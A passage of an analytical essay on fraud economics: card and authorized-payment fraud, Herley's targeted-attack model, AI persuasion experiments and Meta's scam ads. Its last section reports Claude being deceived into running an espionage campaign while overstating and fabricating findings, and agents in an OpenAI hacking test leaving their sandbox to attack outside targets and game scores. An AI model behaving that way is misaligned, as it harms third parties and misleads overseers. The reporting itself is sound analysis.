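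That thirteenfold gap is a useful test of the argument from past defenses, because the same banks and networks handle both kinds of payment with the same money and engineers, yet do far worse when the card isn't present. Part of the gap may exist because payments are harder to score for fraud online, but a thief in a shop also needs a working card, and often its PIN, before the score matters.

It is less clear how much of the online fraud was displaced from shops, because online shopping grew enormously in the same years and would have given thieves more opportunities anyway. Between 2016 and 2025, counterfeit losses on British cards fell by £32 million, and remote losses also fell, by £9 million, rather than rising to replace them.

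### Passcodes and their limits

Since 2020, EU law has required *strong customer authentication* for many electronic payments. The customer must give two different kinds of proof, for example a password and a code sent to their phone. Issuers and merchants can skip this for some payments, such as small or low-risk ones, so a fraud score often determines whether the customer has to authenticate.

The EBA (2025) concludes that the requirement has helped to reduce fraud. Its most striking evidence is that the card-fraud rate is about 17 times higher when the payment goes outside the EEA, where the law doesn't apply, than when it stays within one country. But foreign payments are also more often online, and foreign police and merchants are harder to reach. Australia, which is outside the EU law, has a similar gap. The *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* from AusPayNet, the country's payments industry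 body, reports $10.75 of fraud per $1,000 spent online with overseas merchants, more than ten times the domestic online rate. Those purchases make up 3% of Australian card spending and 52% of the fraud. Much of the European gap may therefore come from other differences between foreign and domestic payments rather than from authentication.

British losses from fraudulent remote purchases fell from £506 million in 2018 to £361 million in 2023, while banks phased in authentication for online payments. Criminals then increasingly persuaded cardholders to read out their one-time passcodes, which they used to make purchases or to add the stolen card to a digital wallet on their own phones. By 2025, losses had risen to £424 million.

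UK Finance credits passcodes with lowering the average loss per case of remote fraud, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. Defenders therefore held total losses steady while spending grew, but many more people had to cancel a card and claim a refund.

### Separating the causes

The statisticians Bolton and Hand distinguish fraud prevention, such as PINs, from fraud detection, which takes over when prevention fails. Chips and passcodes are prevention, and scoring is detection. A rough calculation from the British figures shows how much each could have contributed. The fraud rates imply that card spending grew by about 42% between 2016 and 2025. The last column below shows what losses would have been in 2025 if each type of fraud had grown as fast as spending.

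| Type of fraud | 2016 | 2025 | 2025 at constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase | £432m | £424m | £613m |
| Lost or stolen card | £96m | £110m | £137m |
| Counterfeit card | £37m | £5m | £52m |
| Identity theft | £40m | £54m | £57m |
| Card stolen in the mail | £13m | £3m | £18m |
| Total | £618m | £595m | £877m |

Losses in 2025 were £282 million lower than they would have been at the 2016 rate. Remote purchases account for about two-thirds of that difference and counterfeit cards for about a sixth. Chips therefore can't have caused most of the improvement since 2016, though they probably contributed much more in the decade before. Scoring and authentication are more likely causes.

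The same report also includes figures for prevented fraud, which allow the drop in the fraud rate to be broken down another way. Banks stopped 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025, so the share that got through fell by a fifth. Attempts per £100 of spending fell by about 15%. Together these two changes account for the whole drop in the fraud rate. The 69% reflects more than scoring, because a passcode can also stop a payment, and a thief who tries three stolen cards may count as three attempts.

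Some of the fall in attempts may come from work that involves little or no scoring. In 2025, UK Finance's intelligence unit returned 2.8 million stolen card numbers to the banks that had issued them, so the banks could protect those accounts before thieves used the numbers. The banks also fund a police unit that claims to have saved £273 million that year, across cards and other payments. The effect of liability is the hardest to isolate, because liability works by giving banks and merchants a reason to adopt the other defenses.

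The evidence that scoring helps is stronger for card fraud than for the decline of worms. Scoring improved detection at Mellon before cards had chips, and it is one of the two most likely reasons that British online fraud has grown more slowly than spending. But it works alongside measures that make stolen data harder to use, and fraud rates are many times higher where those measures are missing.

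Card fraud also fits poorly with the idea that defenders contain a threat by spending many times what attackers earn. Losses worldwide were $33.4 billion in 2024. To reach even the 20-to-1 ratio of the spam case, defenders would have to spend about $670 billion a year, or 1.3% of all card purchases and cash withdrawals. Thieves earn less than their victims lose, because they often resell stolen goods at a discount. But even if they kept only half, the required spending would be over $330 billion, well above the $213 billion that Gartner projected for all cybersecurity in 2025. Card companies and banks almost certainly spend much less than that on fraud, and they have still kept losses to a few cents per $100.

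## Scams in which the victim authorizes the payment

Card defenses are designed to detect a thief posing as the customer, so they help much less when a criminal tricks the real customer into paying him. This is *authorized payment fraud*, which British banks call authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The victim might pay a deposit on a car that doesn't exist, invest in a fake fund, or move her savings to a "safe account" because a caller claims to be from her bank.

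When the target is a firm, the FBI calls the scam *business email compromise*. A criminal typically breaks into a supplier's email account, or imitates it, waits until an invoice is due, and tells the firm that the supplier's bank details have changed. A clerk then pays a genuine invoice, for the right amount, into the criminal's account. Other criminals pose as the chief executive and demand an urgent transfer. These emails may contain no link or attachment for a filter to examine, and any sent from the supplier's real account pass sender authentication.

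### Why the payment looks normal

A bank can have less evidence of fraud when a deceived customer makes the payment herself than when a thief makes it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent. A thief who has stolen a password may log in from an unfamiliar device, which is 50 times as common in fraud as in honest payments, and from an unusual location, which is 20 times as common. If the two clues are independent, they raise the odds of fraud to about 1 in 10. A deceived customer uses her own phone at home, so the bank may see only a new payee (10 times as common in fraud) and a large amount (5 times as common). These clues raise the odds to only about 1 in 200, so the bank would have to hold up about 200 honest payments to stop one such fraud.

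UK Finance says that investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the later, larger ones harder to detect. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments per case in 2025. Warnings on the payment screen do little if the victim already trusts the person she is paying.

Banks have a better clue when a criminal redirects a payment meant for someone else, because the name on the receiving account is usually wrong. British banks compare that name with the one the customer typed, a check called confirmation of payee. The difference between the two kinds of scam is visible in UK Finance's loss figures, in millions of pounds:

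| Year | Card fraud | Authorized payment fraud | Redirected payments | Fake goods, investments, romances and advance fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 574 | 421 | 220 | 201 |
| 2021 | 525 | 583 | 284 | 299 |
| 2022 | 556 | 485 | 241 | 245 |
| 2023 | 551 | 460 | 198 | 262 |
| 2024 | 593 | 484 | 160 | 324 |
| 2025 | 595 | 576 | 139 | 437 |

The last two columns divide the authorized total into two groups. Losses from redirected payments have halved since 2021. This group includes invoice and chief-executive scams, the closest British equivalent of business email compromise. Losses from those scams fell from £74 million in 2020 to £47 million in 2025. Losses from the other group, in which the victim pays the person she means to pay, more than doubled between 2020 and 2025.

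Authorized fraud now costs Britain almost as much as card fraud, although there are far fewer cases. The average loss per case in 2025 was about £2,300, compared with £158 for card fraud. Victims of authorized fraud recovered only 61% of the money, while banks refund nearly all card fraud losses.

American figures are harder to compare because the FBI compiles complaints from the public, and most cardholders complain to their bank instead. The FBI recorded $3 billion of losses to business email compromise in 2025 and $282 million to card and check fraud. But the Nilson Report's figures imply about $14 billion of American card fraud in 2024, roughly fifty times the FBI's 2025 figure for card and check fraud. Card fraud therefore probably still causes larger losses, unless firms also leave most email scams unreported.

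### Did fraud move here from cards?

UK Finance thinks better authentication and detection are pushing criminals toward scams, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance: fraud losses reach GBP 660 mln*. Losses in the first half of 2026 fit this explanation. Fraudulent remote card purchases fell by 10% from a year earlier, while authorized fraud rose by 22%, to £316 million.

The evidence that criminals simply switched from card fraud to authorized fraud is weaker over a longer period. If they had, one should have fallen as the other rose. That happened in 2021 and 2022, but the two moved in the same direction in each of the next three years, although card losses barely changed in 2023 and 2025. In the United States, both card fraud and business email compromise have grown over the last three years, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).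 Better card security also gives criminals little reason to target invoices that firms pay by bank transfer.

Theft directly from online bank accounts is a closer substitute for scams. British losses to criminals who log in and transfer the money themselves fell from £197 million in 2020 to £104 million in 2025. If all of that decline had turned into authorized fraud, it would explain £93 million of the £156 million increase, but the true share could be much smaller.

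Criminals also had new opportunities as more people banked by phone. Authorized fraud through mobile banking tripled between 2020 and 2025, to £302 million. Two-thirds of cases in 2025 began online, many with scam advertisements. Some criminals probably switched from other kinds of fraud, but that doesn't explain most of the growth in investment and purchase scams.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

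Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most people who fall for these scams. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, for transfers between UK accounts. Victims can claim up to £85,000 within 13 months of the payment, and firms may deduct up to £100. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it share the cost. Before the rule took effect, many banks followed a voluntary code.

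Liability matters here too, because it changes *L* in the card issuer's threshold for refusing a payment, *C* / (*L* + *C*). Suppose a £10,000 transfer has a 1-in-200 (0.5%) chance of being a scam, and stopping an honest transfer costs the bank £20 (*C*). If the bank owes the victim nothing, its loss *L* is near zero and it should let the payment through. If it must bear half the loss, the threshold is 20 / 5,020, or 0.4%, and it should step in, even though the classifier is the same.

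The consultancy Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) covers the first year of the UK's reimbursement rule. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the policy cut losses by an estimated £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams, and the share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The share is not higher because many losses fall outside the rule. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a blog on financial regulation, puts the fall in losses at about 21%. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), the regulator sees no evidence that refunds have made customers significantly less careful, which is one objection to guaranteeing them.

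The largest improvements were at firms that previously had the most fraud, which the regulator treats as a sign that the incentives work. That is plausible, but firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve the next anyway. Losses were also already down 18% in the first half of 2024, before the rule, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026). Frontier Economics found that firms had been strengthening their controls since 2023, when the regulator began to publish their results.

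UK Finance's figures are difficult to reconcile with the evaluation. The regulator claims that losses covered by the rule fell, not just that they would have been higher without it. But UK Finance reported that losses through Faster Payments, the system that carries most British bank transfers, rose by 20% in 2025, from £384 million to £461 million. UK Finance counts larger businesses and payments above £85,000, which the rule excludes. It also records a scam when the bank confirms it, which for a fake investment can be years after the payment.

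More recent data suggest any fall may not have lasted. According to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began. If that was 88% of the money lost, the average since the rule began, covered losses were about £330 million a year. If the earlier fall was £73 million, or 21%, losses before the rule were about £350 million. This comparison is rough because refunds lag behind payments and the two figures may not cover quite the same scams.

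The consumer group Which? points to sharp increases on two routes that the rule doesn't cover, international transfers and transfers within one bank. Those routes account for £22 million of the £92 million rise in 2025, so criminals avoiding the rule can't explain most of it. UK Finance complains that banks pay for frauds that begin on other companies' platforms, and wants technology and telecoms firms to share the cost. Banks would benefit from this, but the same argument about incentives justified making banks pay.

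### Herley's model of scalable and targeted attacks

Criminals could in principle have researched and deceived each of us individually long before AI. In 2010, Cormac Herley, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explained why they mostly didn't bother. An attacker's revenue is

*N* × *Y* × *V*,

where *N* is the number of people he attacks, *Y* is the yield, or share who become victims, and *V* is the average amount he gets from each victim. Doubling *N* doubles the revenue from any attack, but it doubles the cost only if the attack is targeted.

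Personalizing a message raises the yield from *Y* to *Y*′, but it also costs something. It pays only if

added cost per target < (*Y*′ − *Y*) × *V*.

Herley's example is a spam campaign of 350 million messages that brought in $2,800, or $0.000008 per message. To estimate how much personalization might help, he used a phishing experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic email and 72% for a targeted one, a 4.5-fold increase. The same increase in spam's yield would add 3.5 × $0.000008, or $0.000028, to the revenue per message, which is the most a spammer could spend on personalizing each message without losing money. A summary of the paper gives this limit as about $0.00002. Neither amount would pay for any useful human work, since a minute at the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour costs 12 cents, more than 4,000 times as much.

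A targeted attacker therefore needs more valuable victims. If she spends an hour on each attempt, at $7.25 an hour, the spammer's $2,800 buys only 386 attempts, and each must bring in $7.25 on average to break even. Business email compromise easily meets this condition. Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) gives 21,442 complaints and close to $2.8 billion in losses for 2024, or about $130,000 per complaint. At that rate, one success in 18,000 attempts would cover the attacker's time, though not the expense of breaking into mailboxes or laundering the money. The attacker also has to identify worthwhile targets, which is easier because companies publish the names of their executives.

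*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that most people have been safe from targeted attacks because they aren't worth the trouble. In its example, a thief could open an account if he knew the name of the owner's dog, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the few accounts he could open with them would be worth.

### When personalization costs almost nothing

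A language model can look up the name of a target's dog and write the email. If it does both for $0.0001 per message, that is still more than three times what personalization is worth to Herley's spammer, whose campaign brought in roughly $100 per sale, so personalizing pill advertisements wouldn't pay. With the same yields, personalization would start to pay at about $360 per victim, compared with more than $400,000 if each message took a minute of human labor. British purchase scams, the type of authorized fraud with the smallest losses, took £671 on average in 2025, which is above the $360 threshold.

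AI also reduces the time that scammers waste on people who never pay. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats the scammer as having his own classification problem, in which a false positive is a person who replies but never sends money. As likely victims become rarer, the share of them that he can profitably attack drops sharply. An absurd opening email helps because skeptical people don't answer it.

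If talking to each respondent takes $20 of labor and a victim pays $2,000, the scammer breaks even when one respondent in 100 pays. If a model can hold the conversations for 20 cents per respondent, one in 10,000 is enough. The scammer can then write a believable first email and keep talking to cautious people he previously had to screen out.

In the Barracuda study, emails impersonating executives or suppliers were much less often AI-written than ordinary spam as of April 2025, even though AI should help criminals most with impersonation. Herley's model may explain the difference, because the effort of writing an email was never much of an obstacle to a scam that brings in $130,000 when it succeeds.

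### How persuasive AI is

Cheap conversations help a scammer only if they persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an update of a June 2026 preprint, provides the strongest evidence on whether they do. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

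The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI remained more persuasive.

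The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it persuaded. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, which matters for scams because scammers don't need to be accurate.

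In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These results don't transfer directly to fraud. Giving away part of a £1 bonus to a famous charity is much easier than sending one's savings to a stranger, and the participants had little reason to suspect a trick. The effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, though a purchase scam only has to work until the money has gone.

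The speed result matters more for scams. An AI that poses as someone's boss or girlfriend has to type no faster than a person, and at that speed it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. But a gang hardly needs a more persuasive AI if it can run thousands of conversations at once, each as persuasive as an elite debater's.

### Have losses risen accordingly?

Losses have risen, but far less than the cost of writing a persuasive message has fallen. The FBI counted AI-related scams for the first time in 2025, and FOX 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) puts the total at 22,364 complaints and $893 million, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses. The AI total is probably a serious undercount, since victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them.

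Total losses avoid that problem. American complaints about business email compromise barely changed between 2023 and 2024, and losses then rose by about 9% in 2025. The equivalent British scams have declined. Scams that depend on long conversations have grown much faster. British investment-scam losses rose by 40% in 2025 and were 29% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports $7.2 billion of American losses to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, with 48% more complaints than in 2024. One would expect this pattern if AI had made patient, personal deception easier, but more scam advertising and easier cryptocurrency payments could also explain it. The totals can't separate these causes.

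### Is cashing out the real bottleneck?

One explanation for the modest increase is that collecting the money before a bank freezes it was always harder than persuading the victim. Criminals often rely on *mules*, people who let them pass stolen money through their accounts. Herley observed that thieves already had more stolen bank passwords than they could use because mules were scarce. If a gang can deceive 100 people a month but has enough mule accounts for only 20, making persuasion ten times cheaper saves it some wages without adding any victims. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues more generally that when one step of an attack is automated, the remaining steps, including money laundering, become the limit.

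The argument suggests that money mules are a good target for defenders, and finding them doesn't require an AI to judge whether the victim is sincere. British banks report that they disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, and the reimbursement rule gives the receiving bank a financial reason to look for more.

The largest cryptocurrency scams rely on compounds in Southeast Asia where trafficked workers talk to victims for hours. Gangs would have little reason to hold so many people captive if the number of conversations they could carry on didn't significantly limit what they earn, and a language model can replace that labor.

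Cashing out has also become easier since Herley wrote. Complaints involving cryptocurrency made up $11.3 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half, and a scammer who receives cryptocurrency directly from a victim needs no mule. British losses through international transfers tripled between 2020 and 2025, to £70 million. The fraud-detection company BioCatch says in its foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals now use deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) to get past identity checks when they open accounts. AI may therefore help scammers cash out as well as persuade victims, though BioCatch sells defenses against this technique and gives no figure for how often it works.

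## Fake accounts and scam advertising on Meta's platforms

Many of the scams in the previous section begin with an advertisement or a fake profile on a social network. Meta owns several of the largest networks, and Zuckerberg cites them as proof that better-equipped defenders win. Few defenders are better equipped than Meta, whose capital spending reached $31 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone (Verdict, 2026), nearly as much as the world lost to card fraud in all of 2024.

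### Detecting fake accounts from their connections

A scammer can make a fake profile look genuine because he controls everything on it. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey of detection methods, lists the clues a single account offers, such as its username, age, posts and IP address. The scammer can change most of these once he learns that they expose the account as fake.

A scammer has much more control over his own account than over the accounts connected to it. For example, he decides how many friend requests he sends, but not how many his friends send. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that relies on this difference and that Facebook had by then used for more than two years. The system follows an account's links to friends, groups, devices and internet addresses, then follows the links from those. It summarizes what it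 finds in more than 20,000 numbers, such as the average age of the friends' accounts. If a script registers a thousand accounts from one internet address, each profile may look ordinary, but the shared address connects them.

The engineers left out the account's own features because an experimental version that used them had learned that spammers post links, and it flagged almost everyone who posted one. Spammers could also evade it easily by putting the web address inside a photo.

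Expert labels are expensive, so the engineers trained the system in two stages. They first trained a neural network on more than 30 million accounts that simpler rules or user reports had marked as abusive, although 5% to 10% of these labels were wrong. The network learned to compress the 20,000 numbers into a much shorter list. The engineers then used 240,000 accounts labeled by experts to train a second classifier to score that list.

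Xu and colleagues tested the system on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. An older classifier, which used only an account's own behavior, could not reach 95% *precision* (the share of flagged accounts that really are abusive) at any threshold. The new system found half of the abusive accounts at that precision.

To measure the new system's effect on Facebook as a whole, reviewers labeled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day for a month. They estimated that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive. With the accounts that only the new system had caught added back, the share would have been 5.2%, so the system reduced abusive accounts by about 27%. This assumes that Facebook's other defenses would not have caught those accounts later. Attackers had adapted to earlier detection systems within hours, but Facebook saw no sign that they had adapted to this one.

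The system used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power. The accounts it removed had been using more than that, so Facebook's total computing load fell.

The method works poorly on accounts with few connections, which Xu and colleagues considered less harmful. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a way around the method. People mostly in Pakistan had mass-produced about 575,000 accounts and left them dormant, probably so that scammers could use them once they looked old and trustworthy. The accounts had no behavior to classify, but their names helped give them away because a program had strung Hindi letters together unpronounceably. A more careful supplier could avoid this mistake by using a list of real names.

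### What billions of removals measure

Meta removed or otherwise acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026) reports that the company found 99.9% of the fourth-quarter accounts before anyone reported them. An advertising trade group's analysis in PPC Land put the total for 2025 at 3.5 billion.

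Yet Meta's estimate of the fake accounts that remained also rose between those two quarters, from 4% to 5% of Facebook's daily users. On a service with 2 billion daily users, 5% is 100 million accounts. Social Media Today notes that many people doubt such estimates because they encounter fake profiles themselves.

The number of removals depends heavily on how many accounts attackers create. Suppose a spammer's script registers 1,000 accounts a day and Meta deletes them all within minutes. If the spammer doubles his output, removals double too, though users are no safer. Meta also doesn't count accounts it blocks during sign-up, so a better sign-up filter could make removals fall. The total includes some harmless accounts, such as personal profiles that people make for their pets.

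The share of remaining accounts that are fake is a better measure, and it has hardly changed. In slides for their 2021 paper, Xu and colleagues cited 1.3 billion removals in the last quarter of 2020 and estimated that 5% of monthly users were abusive. Five years later, the figures were 1.1 billion and 5% of daily users. The percentages have different bases, but they give no sign that Meta is gaining on attackers. One possible explanation, from Xu and colleagues, is that attackers revise their methods until they get through or run out of money, so constant effort on both sides leads to an equilibrium.

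Meta has therefore contained fake accounts well enough that billions of people still use Facebook. It may have had to improve its defenses considerably to hold the share of fake accounts steady. But a steady share is weak support for Zuckerberg's claim that Meta's systems improve faster than its adversaries do.

### Revenue from suspect advertisements

Scammers can reach likely victims without a network of friends by paying Meta to show them ads. In November 2025, Reuters published an investigation based on internal Meta documents from 2021 to 2025, which Gulf Times reprinted as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud,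 which brought in about $7 billion a year.

Those last two figures imply that a thousand showings cost roughly $1.28. Getting a thousand spam emails into inboxes cost $6.67 at the 2008 retail price of spam, with 1.2% of messages getting through. On these rough numbers, a scammer could reach people more cheaply by paying Meta than by getting past spam filters.

Meta's systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud, and the company banned advertisers only when that probability was at least 95%. By the card issuer's formula, *C* / (*L* + *C*), a 95% threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser costs Meta 19 times as much as keeping a fraudulent one. The issuer in the earlier example refused payments once the probability of fraud reached 9%. Some of this gap is reasonable, because a ban can ruin an honest business, while a refused shopper can usually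 pay with another card. Still, if Meta's systems accurately gave each of 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of being fraudulent, about 800 of them would be fraudsters and Meta would ban none.

Meta instead charged suspected scammers below the threshold more to win ad auctions. This drives out the least profitable scams, but a scammer who earns enough from each victim can pay the higher price. Meta sells fewer suspect ads but earns more from each. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

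Several of the problems had little to do with the classifier's quality. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud seven times without being blocked, and some large spenders accumulated more than 500 strikes. In 2023, safety staff estimated that each week users sent about 100,000 valid reports of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, only 23% broke Meta's rules as written.

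A 2023 planning document shows that Meta, despite its wealth, ordered its safety staff to restrict their use of its computing power because it was devoting so many resources to virtual reality and AI.

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Even if the team never blocked an honest advertiser, it could therefore cut at most 4% of that income. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

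Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to a document from November 2024, its income from the riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement, and its leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy. Managers planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned advertising from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

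### Meta's response

Stone told Reuters the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10.1% projection "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months.

Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. As with hate speech, this rate doesn't show how many ads Meta missed. The fall in user reports is better evidence of progress, although people may also stop reporting scams if Meta ignores their reports.

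Meta has made clear progress against scams that impersonate celebrities. Its August 2026 threat report says improved detection helped cut user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities by over 80%. Scammers then began posing as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check.

Meta is also verifying its advertisers' identities. According to BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts*, it wants verified advertisers to generate 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. Like sender authentication in email, verification makes it harder for a banned scammer to return, and it doesn't require Meta to recognize his next ad. How much this helps depends largely on who remains unverified. Meta says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as ice cream shops, but it once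 projected that about 10% of its revenue would come from scams and banned goods.

### Regulators and courts

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta had listed scam ads as a risk in four consecutive annual assessments, and that the risk had stayed largely the same. The Commission also says Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures against fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk. It wants Meta to verify advertisers. It also wants Meta to exchange information about suspected scams with banks, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). Meta rejects the findings and can contest them before the Commission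 decides.

The fine could be up to 6% of Meta's worldwide annual revenue. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the spring quarter. At that rate, the maximum fine is about $14.6 billion, roughly two years of income from the clearest scam ads at the 2024 rate. The threat of a fine would deter Meta only if the company thought one near the maximum was fairly likely. According to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*, Poland has asked the Commission for a fine of €250 million, which Meta made from those ads in about two weeks.

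American courts have not decided whether Meta is responsible for the ads. A California county sued the company over scams in May 2026, and Rhode Island became the first state to do so in October. Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads* reports that the state wants Meta to pay penalties, compensate consumers and give up its profits from the ads. Meta calls the suit unfounded. A law professor quoted in Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia* says the court will have to decide whether Meta did more than passively host the ads.

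Investors suing Meta have had less success so far. A federal judge dismissed two proposed class actions over pump-and-dump schemes that cost investors nearly $30 million, ruling that federal securities law barred their claims, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

Other plaintiffs argue that Meta has the capacity to keep scammers off Facebook (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026). Meta replies that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Both claims can be true, since Meta could be failing to keep out scammers it is able to stop, even if it never promised to block all misleading content.

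### Bearing the loss or earning from the traffic

A card issuer that must refund a fraud loses money when its classifier misses one. An advertising platform gets paid. Suppose an advertiser spends *r*, and a scam costs the platform *H* in fines, lost users and damaged trust. Banning an honest advertiser costs the platform *r*. Keeping a fraudulent one costs only *H* − *r*, because scammers pay for their ads too. Putting these costs into the issuer's formula gives a threshold of

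*r* / [(*H* − *r*) + *r*] = *r* / *H*.

If *H* is smaller than *r*, the threshold is above 100%, and the platform loses money by banning even a proven scammer. For example, if a scammer spends $1,000 on ads and takes $5,000 from his victims, but the platform expects only $500 of harm to itself, a company that cared only about profit would keep him. If the platform had to refund half of the victims' losses, *H* would rise to $3,000, and it should ban any such advertiser whose probability of fraud exceeded 33%.

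Stone in effect argues that *H* is large, because users and legitimate advertisers dislike scams. That is probably true in the long run, but Meta receives advertising revenue immediately, while trust erodes slowly and its loss is hard to trace to particular ads.

Meta's record on fake accounts and scam ads is a partial test of whether incentives matter, because the company had the same wealth and engineering talent available for both problems. Facebook built a sophisticated system to find fake accounts, whose removal saved it computing power. Removing scam ads cost it revenue, and a 2022 document acknowledged a "lack of investment" in detecting scams automatically. In April 2025, an internal review of online forums where fraudsters discuss their trade concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. This suggests that Meta could have done better, although Google also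 sells advertising and so faces a similar temptation.

The comparison between fake accounts and scam ads is imperfect. Meta has not eliminated fake accounts, and some of them post the scam ads. Scam advertisers may also be harder to identify, since a fake user has to imitate a social life while a fraudulent shop only has to look like a new business. But the difficulty of identifying them can't explain why Meta kept advertisers with hundreds of strikes or rejected valid user reports, because in those cases it already had evidence of the fraud.

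## AI agents as attackers and defenders in 2025 and 2026

Spammers, ransomware gangs and scam advertisers use automation, but people still run their operations. The argument's last premise also covers AI systems that do most of the attacking themselves. Good evidence about such attacks begins only in September 2025.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

That month, Anthropic discovered that a group it links to the Chinese state was using its model Claude to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the most important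 steps, such as the move from studying a network to attacking it.

This division of labor matters because the supply of skilled labor limits targeted attacks. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. An operator who gives ten minutes to a job that takes Claude four hours could in principle supervise 24 such jobs at once. The real number would be lower, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as when it claimed to have stolen credentials that did not work. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

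Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. It doesn't say how long the campaign had been running by then, or whether any victims had noticed. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them and warned the affected organizations. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data.

Anthropic could cut the group off because every request to Claude went through the company's servers. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and might never have learned of the attacks. Claude's training to refuse harmful work was a weaker defense, because the operators deceived Claude about their purpose. Anthropic has since studied other misuse of its models and says it has updated the classifiers that look for the most dangerous users.

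### How OpenAI's agents got out

In the July 2026 case, AI agents attacked targets outside their test without being told to. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. To see what they could do, it had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work and relied on a sandbox to contain the models. According to OpenAI, 198 of the exercises remain unsolved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on these looked for other ways to earn a passing score.

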